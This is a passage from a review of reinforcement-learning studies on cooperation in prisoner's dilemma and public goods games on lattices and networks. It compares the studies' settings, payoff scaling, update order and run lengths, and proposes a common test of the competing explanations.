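The evidence that path length matters is weaker. Rewiring shortens paths, but it also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours and gives some agents more links than others. Shorter paths alone made almost no difference to Weng and Lee's agents, although the average distance between agents fell from about 15 steps on the lattice to about 6 on the random network where each agent had four neighbours.

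In further experiments, agents could choose their partners from the whole population. Mutual cooperation became common, whereas random matching on dense networks had led to mutual defection. This strengthens Ren and Zeng's case for partner choice, because the agents in these experiments learned from game payoffs alone, while Ren and Zeng's had a reward designed to imitate social learning.

When agents saw only one past action, telling them who their opponent was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. With five or ten past actions, it recovered to above 50%. Son and colleagues explain that a defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it selects, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many agents.

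### The main studies side by side

The table gives the basic settings of studies that represent the main approaches. It omits the learning rates of neural networks, which are not comparable with α in a Q-table.

| Study | Game | What an agent sees | Learning rule | α, γ, ε | Updating | Population | Run length | Cooperation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Strong, b = 0.2 | Both players' last moves | Q-learning | α and γ varied, ε = 0.01 | Together | One pair | Over 4 million rounds | High at low α and high γ |
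| Ku and colleagues | Strong, b = 0.1 | Number of cooperating neighbours | Q-learning | 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 | Together | 50 × 50 | 2 million rounds | About 30% at best |
| Sheng and colleagues | Strong, b = 0.1 | Cooperating neighbours and own last move | Q-learning, with or without tit-for-tat players | 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 | Together | 100 × 100 | 2 million rounds | 29% alone, 86% in an equal mixture |
| Mangold and colleagues | Weak, b from 1 to 2 | Own last move | Q-learning | 0.75, 0.8, 0.02 | One at a time | 100 × 100 | 20,000 steps | Low on a full lattice |
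| Li and colleagues | Weak, b = 1.5, reputation in reward | Own last move | Q-learning | 0.8, 0.8, baseline 0.02 | One at a time | 200 × 200 | 100,000 steps | About 60% or nearly 100%, depending on reputation's weight |
| Yang, Jiang and colleagues | Strong, b varied | Share of cooperators nearby | SARSA, mixed with copying | 0.3, 0.9, 0.02 | Together | 200 × 200 | Up to 500,000 rounds | Highest with 70 to 80% direct learners |
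| Weng and Lee | Strong, b from 0.1 to 0.4 | Own and neighbours' last moves | One shared deep Q-network | γ = 0.99, softmax | Together | 30 × 30 | 100,000 steps | Falls as exploration rises |
| Son and colleagues | Strong, equivalent to b = 0.25 | Opponent's last move | Separate deep Q-networks | γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 | After each round | 32 agents, no lattice | 100,000 rounds | Mostly mutual defection on dense networks |
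| Yang, Xiang and colleagues | Public goods | Own move, local and global cooperation | Multi-agent PPO | γ = 0.99 | Together | 200 × 200 | 1,000 iterations | None below r = 5, full above |

Any two rows differ in more than one respect, so the cooperation levels cannot be ranked directly. Some of these differences matter much more than others.

### The scale of the payoffs

Some programs add up an agent's payoffs from its four neighbours, while others average them. The sum is four times the average. If the starting Q-values are also four times as large, all later Q-values are too. The same action therefore has the higher value, and an epsilon-greedy agent makes the same choices.

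Researchers usually use the same starting values whether they average payoffs or add them. With starting values drawn between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.01, the long-run value of mutual defection is about 0.055 with averaged payoffs, and about 6% of the starting values for cooperation fall below it. With added payoffs, the long-run value is about 0.22, and about 22% fall below it. Bertrand and colleagues proved that starting values affect cooperation between pairs of players that share a table of values, so the choice between averaging and adding payoffs could have some effect on a lattice too.

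It probably does not explain why Q-learners on their own reached 29% cooperation in one of the tit-for-tat studies and 47% in the study with conditional cooperators. Those two studies also gave agents different information, which seems the likelier cause, because a third study, on punishment, gave agents the same information as the conditional-cooperator study and also found 47% cooperation without punishment.

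With softmax choice, the payoff scale affects behaviour even if the starting values are scaled with it. Multiplying all payoffs by four has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent takes the lower-valued action 27% of the time when the gap in value is 0.1, but only 1.8% of the time when the gap is 0.4. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states whether it adds or averages payoffs. The same applies to K in the Fermi rule.

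Adding a constant to every payoff also changes neither kind of choice, except, again, through the starting values. Son and colleagues shifted their payoffs so that mutual defection gives −0.2 per game. At γ = 0.99, mutual defection forever is then worth about −20, so a neural network whose estimates begin near zero is very optimistic at first. Still, most of their agents on dense networks ended up defecting.

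### From the weak game to the strong one

The weak and strong games differ in the payoff S, not in overall scale. In the notation used both by Weng and Lee and by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, T = 1 + D_g and S = −D_r. The weak game sets D_r to zero, and the strong game sets it equal to D_g. Weng and Lee cite earlier findings that cooperation responds more to D_r than to D_g, so switching games changes the more influential parameter.

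Results from the weak game therefore need a separate test in the strong game, especially those that depend on defectors earning nothing from one another, such as the chessboard patterns and the cooperation that survives at high temptation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues varied D_g and D_r separately for agents that learned whom to copy, but kept them equal for agents that chose their own actions.

### Update order and run length

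Cooperation based on outdated value estimates is the most sensitive to whether agents act at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studied two stateless Q-learners that could each set a high price (cooperate) or a low one (defect). When they updated their prices simultaneously, they alternated between cooperation and defection. When they took turns, cooperation fell to about the competitive level.

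The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows why. They recovered because both returned to cooperation in the same round. If Alice alone had revised her action, Bob would still have been defecting, and she would have defected again at her next turn.

Coupling should therefore contribute less in the models of Mangold and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, where agents act one at a time, than in the model of Ku and colleagues. An easy way to find out how much of the 30% in Ku and colleagues' model depends on simultaneous moves would be to run it with agents acting one at a time.

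Run lengths are harder to compare by the number of steps alone. An agent in Mangold and colleagues' basic model tries its lower-valued action about 200 times, compared with 10,000 times in Ku and colleagues' model. But the agent in Mangold and colleagues' model learns 7.5 times as much from each try and has two rows to fill instead of five, so the longer run provides less than three times as much learning per row.

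Escaping from mutual defection is different, because two neighbours usually have to try cooperation at the same time. If each step is treated as a round, a given pair would do so about 50 times in the longer run and only twice in the shorter one at these exploration rates. A short run can therefore give agents enough time to learn the value of each action but not enough to discover cooperation. It can also end before cooperation recovers. In the SARSA mixtures, cooperation fell before it rose, and one population in *Emergence of cooperation* took tens of millions of steps to become cooperative.

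### How widely each explanation has support

| Explanation | Learning rules | Payoffs | Noise or exploration | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed places protect cooperators | Bush-Mosteller | Donation game, two benefit levels | Several error rates | None known for the comparison with shuffled places |
| Reciprocity in pairs | Q-learning, Expected SARSA, deep Q-network | Several forms | Exploration from 0.01 to 0.2 | Yes |
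| Reciprocity on a lattice | Q-learning with separate tables | Mainly strong game | Mainly 0.01 | None known outside one research group |
| Lévy payoff noise | Q-learning | One study | Lévy, Gaussian and no noise | None known |
| Mixed kinds of learner | Q-learning, SARSA, gradient ascent | Mainly strong game or donation game | Mainly 0.01 to 0.02 on lattices | Yes for a gain, but not for the best proportions |
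| Social signals in the reward | Q-learning, PPO | Weak, strong and public goods games | Wide range in one study | Yes, but the reward changes the dilemma |
| Reputation that guides exploration only | Q-learning | Weak game | Varies with reputation | None known |

Li Chen, a physicist at Shaanxi Normal University, co-authored the lattice studies by Ku and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues, as well as the pair study by Ding and colleagues. These studies are therefore less independent than their number may suggest. Their agreement shows that the results hold across related models, but it is weaker evidence that another team, writing its own program, would find the same levels of cooperation.

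The most widely supported finding is that a low learning rate and a high discount factor favour cooperation, both in pairs and in larger populations. Zheng and colleagues report from studies of other games that the same settings also favour trust and the fair division of money. Results from the neural-network model of Wang, Yang and colleagues support the benefit of a high discount factor.

However, weighting future rewards heavily does not ensure cooperation. The PPO agents and those of Son and colleagues both had a discount factor of 0.99, and both often settled on defection.

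### A common test

Zheng and colleagues call for systematic comparisons between reinforcement learning and other learning rules. For the lattice, researchers could start with one program and change only the learning rule. It would be useful to compare Q-learning, Bush-Mosteller learning, and PPO with a separate policy for each agent. SARSA would add little at low exploration rates.

The program would keep T at 1.1 and set S to 0, −0.05 and −0.1, moving from the weak game to the strong one in two steps. It would use exploration rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, or random errors at the same rates for the other two rules, and let agents update either together or one at a time. Each of the 54 combinations would run from two starting points, one favouring cooperation and one favouring defection, until the two gave the same result or had clearly settled at different levels.

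Researchers would first run all the combinations with no added ingredient, then add payoff noise, tit-for-tat neighbours or visible reputations one at a time. The reward would always be the game payoff. They would measure the actions agents prefer as well as those they take, so that random choices are not mistaken for learned cooperation.

The competing explanations differ on which changes should reduce cooperation. Cooperation that depends on stale values should fall when agents update one at a time. Reciprocity should survive that change but disappear among Bush-Mosteller learners, which keep no record of their neighbours' moves. If clusters are responsible, shuffling the agents' places should remove the gain in cooperation, even if each agent's neighbours still respond to what it does, for example by copying its last move wherever it made it. An ingredient that raises cooperation at S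 = 0 but not at S = −0.1 depends on the tie in the weak game, and one that works only with Q-learning depends on how that algorithm stores and updates its values.
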